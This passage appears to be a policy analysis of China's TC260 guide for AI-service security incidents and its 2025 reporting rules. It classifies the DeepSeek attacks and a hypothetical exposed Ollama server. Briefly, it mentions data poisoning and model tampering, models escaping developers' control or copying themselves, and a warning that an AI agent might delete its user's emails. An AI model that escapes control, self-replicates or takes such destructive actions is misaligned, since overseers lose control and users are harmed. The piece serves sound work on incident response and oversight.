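According to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025), the guide has ten categories of incident. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) trace them to GB/T 20986-2023, a national standard for classifying cyber incidents of all kinds. The standard's categories are malicious programs, network attacks, data security, information content, equipment failures, operating violations, security hazards, abnormal behaviour, force majeure and "other".

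None of these categories is specific to AI, but TC260 gives AI examples for some of them. Data security incidents include data poisoning, in which someone plants false or harmful material in the data a model learns from. Network attacks include tampering with a model and flooding its service with traffic. If a chatbot explains how to break into a computer, that is an information content incident, because the harm lies in what the model wrote.

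Trivium China's *TC260 releases genAI content control standard* (2025) treats the guide mainly as a tool for controlling content. The guide recommends keeping keyword libraries, among other preparations, which fits that reading. But it also covers attacks and leaks broadly enough to apply to the events of early 2025.

An operator decides how severe an incident is by weighing three factors:

- the importance of the affected service and data
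- the business loss
- the harm to society

AI security incidents fall into four levels. Level 1, "especially major", includes large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security. Level 2, "major", includes mass leaks of sensitive personal data. Level 3 is "significant" and Level 4 is "general". Providers should report incidents at Levels 1 to 3 immediately and include Level 4 incidents in routine reports, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security*.

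The guide divides the work into four stages:

1. **Preparation.** The provider sets up a response team, writes a plan for each category and level of incident, trains staff and holds drills.
2. **Monitoring and early warning.** It watches the model's inputs, outputs and parameters (its weights) as well as the system's traffic, with automatic alerts.
3. **Response.** Staff classify the incident, start the matching plan and contain the damage, for example by suspending the service or retraining the model. They report to regulators, restore the service and test it.
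4. **Review.** The provider looks for the causes and updates its plans, training and tests.

The second stage would detect things that outside scans miss. For example, if an intruder replaced a model with an altered copy of the same name, checking the model's parameters would reveal the change. But the company does this monitoring on its own system, so the state learns of an incident only if the company reports it or an official asks.

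China is also promoting work on AI security incidents abroad. Its industry ministry is one of the contributors to *2nd Revised baseline text for X.sim-genAI Guidelines for security incident management* (2026), a draft at the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency.

### Two incidents classified under the guide

The events of January 2025 predate both the final guide and the current reporting rules, so classifying them shows only how officials might treat similar incidents now. The table's second case is the hypothetical district office described earlier, whose router exposed its Ollama server while a contractor worked from home.

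| Question | Attacks on DeepSeek | District office's Ollama server |
|---|---|---|
| Does the guide apply? | Yes, DeepSeek serves the public | Probably not, only staff use the model |
| Category | Network attack. **Missing:** how much of the disruption the attacks caused | Security hazard if nobody got in. **Missing:** whether anyone did |
| Importance of service and data | A very popular chatbot and API. **Missing:** which essential services relied on the API | One model for forty employees. **Missing:** whether it contained internal information |
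| Business loss | **Missing:** lost income and the cost of defence | Probably small. **Missing:** computing time used by strangers |
| Social harm | Inconvenience to users. **Missing:** how many lost access, and for how long | None known. **Missing:** whether strangers used the model to harm others |
| Provisional level | 3 | 4 |

The category of the DeepSeek incident depends on whether hostile traffic or genuine users overwhelmed the servers, and the public evidence is not enough to tell. If genuine users were the main cause, "equipment failure" might fit better than "network attack".

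The Level 3 rating is a judgement based on the service's popularity and about twelve days of recorded trouble. Nothing known about the floods resembles the examples for Levels 1 and 2. Level 4 would be reasonable if most existing users had kept their access and lost little.

The database that DeepSeek left open in the same week is a separate data security incident. It could be more severe than the floods, because a mass leak of sensitive personal data is an example of a Level 2 incident. Its severity is uncertain because it is not known whether anyone besides the researchers at Wiz found the logs, or how many people appeared in them.

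The category of the office's server could change as the administrator learns more. An open port that nobody has used is a hazard. If a stranger deletes or replaces the model, the incident becomes a network attack. If the stranger extracts confidential instructions stored with the model, it is also a data security incident. The incident would justify a higher level if, for example, the office had trained the model on residents' medical or police records.

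The guide probably does not cover this office. TC260 wrote it to help carry out China's 2023 measures on generative AI, which Zhang and colleagues describe as rules for public-facing systems. The office offers its model only to its forty employees, and the model does not become a public service because an outsider finds the port. The guide might apply if the office used the model to answer residents' questions, as Guiyang does with its public hotline.

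TC260 has also written a guideline for individuals who use other companies' AI services. USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline* describes the guideline's recommendation to use legitimate sources and its warning that AI can give misleading answers. An organisation that runs its own model for its staff is neither a public provider nor an individual user, and the Ollama notices were aimed at this kind of operator.

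### What the operators would have to report

The Cyberspace Administration's incident-reporting measures took effect on 1 November 2025. They apply to network operators, meaning those who own or manage a network or provide services through one, so they cover both DeepSeek and the district office. Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025) notes that other laws already required reporting. The measures add deadlines and numerical thresholds.

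An incident must cause harm to a network, a system or its data and have a negative effect on the country, society or the economy, according to CBL Translations' *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*. The operator then compares it with four severity levels. Huld, in *Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules in Effect November 1*, lists the thresholds for "relatively serious", the lowest level that operators must report. They include:

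- disruption to the daily services of more than 100,000 people
- a leak of personal information about more than one million people
- a direct loss of more than 5 million yuan (about $700,000)

These levels resemble those in the TC260 guide but are based on different criteria. An operator could rate an incident Level 3 under the guide because of its social harm, even though it meets none of the thresholds for compulsory reporting.

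DeepSeek would probably have to report a similar attack today. Its app was at the top of the download charts, so the disruption very likely affected more than 100,000 people, though it is unclear whether a chatbot counts as a "daily service". A loss of 5 million yuan would make the attack reportable either way, but DeepSeek has not published a figure for its losses.

An ordinary operator has four hours to report an incident to its provincial cyberspace authority. If the four hours started when DeepSeek began investigating, at 21:33 on 27 January, the deadline would have been 01:33 the next day, about an hour and a half before the attacks peaked. The first report could only have described an attack in progress. The measures let the operator start with basic facts about the system and the incident, then send its analysis of the cause within 24 hours. DeepSeek closed the incident on 8 February,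 so a final report would have been due by 10 March.

The deadline would drop to one hour if the state had designated DeepSeek's systems as critical information infrastructure, a legal category for networks whose failure would seriously harm the country. Whether it has done so is also unknown.

DeepSeek already had a general duty to report under the Cybersecurity Law in force in January 2025, so the authorities may have received a confidential account of the attacks.

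The district office would not have to report the open port. If nobody used the port, the exposure caused no harm, so it does not meet the definition of an incident. If a stranger deleted the model and forty employees lost their chatbot for a day, the incident would almost certainly be "ordinary", the level that requires no report. The office would still have to fix the exposure and tell the police if it suspected a crime. A leak of important government data could raise the level, even for a small office.

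The thresholds also leave a gap when the same incident affects many small operators. Suppose a malicious program deletes the models on 5,000 office servers, each with forty users, in one day. About 200,000 people lose a work tool, twice the threshold for a compulsory report, but no office has to report because each counts only its own forty users. The authorities would have to learn of the attack from voluntary reports, police complaints, security companies or scans.

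The reports that do arrive could become a valuable source of information about AI incidents. In answers to reporters on the news site Huanqiu, the Cyberspace Administration said people could report through a website on CNCERT/CC's domain or through CNCERT/CC's WeChat account, which suggests that CNCERT/CC handles at least part of the work. Operators must describe the affected systems, the likely attackers and the flaws they exploited, but they do not have to say whether AI was involved. Someone would have to sort the reports to count those that concerned AI.

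### Preparing for catastrophes

Zhang and colleagues argue that China has rules for checking models before release and reporting incidents afterwards, but that its mechanisms for preventing an AI catastrophe are underdeveloped. They define a catastrophe as an event that one could expect to cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. Their two main examples are a model that helps someone build a weapon of mass destruction and one that escapes its developers' control. They compare the measures they favor to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes.

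The TC260 guide already calls for a good deal of preparation, including response teams, drills and constant monitoring. These measures mainly help a company notice and contain problems in a service that is already running. For example, if a company trained a model that could guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus, the guide would help the company respond when a user asked for instructions. It does not call for testing for that ability before release, or for deciding in advance what to do if the test is positive.

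China's standard for assessing generative AI services before release covers 31 risks concerning content, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability. A draft from February 2024 also told providers to pay attention to models that might copy themselves, write malware or help make biological or chemical weapons.

To fill the gap, Zhang and colleagues propose that developers adopt frontier safety policies. In such a policy, a company names a dangerous ability, sets a threshold for it and commits to particular safeguards if a model reaches it. For the virus example, the company might promise to keep the model off the market until outside experts had tested its safeguards. Regulators could refuse to register a model whose developer had no such policy or had not run the tests.

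This argument holds for catastrophic risks. AI Safety in China likewise finds that the guide refers only briefly to attacks carried out with AI, and not at all to loss of control or other dangerous misuse. But China has made a number of preparations for AI incidents in general, and Zhang and colleagues themselves describe the existing rules as a foundation.

Some of their evidence about official concern is weaker. They argue that the emergency plan shows the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic risks because it lists AI security beside earthquakes and epidemics, but the same list includes crop pests and traffic, which makes this doubtful. They also treat CNCERT/CC's warning that OpenClaw might delete its user's emails as a real case of an AI acting against its user's intentions, but the words they quote describe only what could happen.

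Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that safety policies have limits, since tests can miss dangers nobody has anticipated and companies may not keep their promises. The American developer Anthropic published the first such policy, but the February 2026 version dropped a commitment to pause development. Three Chinese companies that promised in 2024 to publish safety frameworks had not done so. Zhang and colleagues see this as a reason to make the policies compulsory. A legal requirement might not be enough. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) questions whether China can enforce the stricter parts of its existing standard while AI companies compete so fiercely.

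Zhang and colleagues also suggest that authorities and companies that rent out computing power could watch for signs of a model copying itself without permission. No Chinese notice about Ollama or OpenClaw describes such AI-specific monitoring. CNCERT/CC's testing initiative could provide another part of what the researchers want, if the testers look for dangerous abilities as well as ordinary security flaws.
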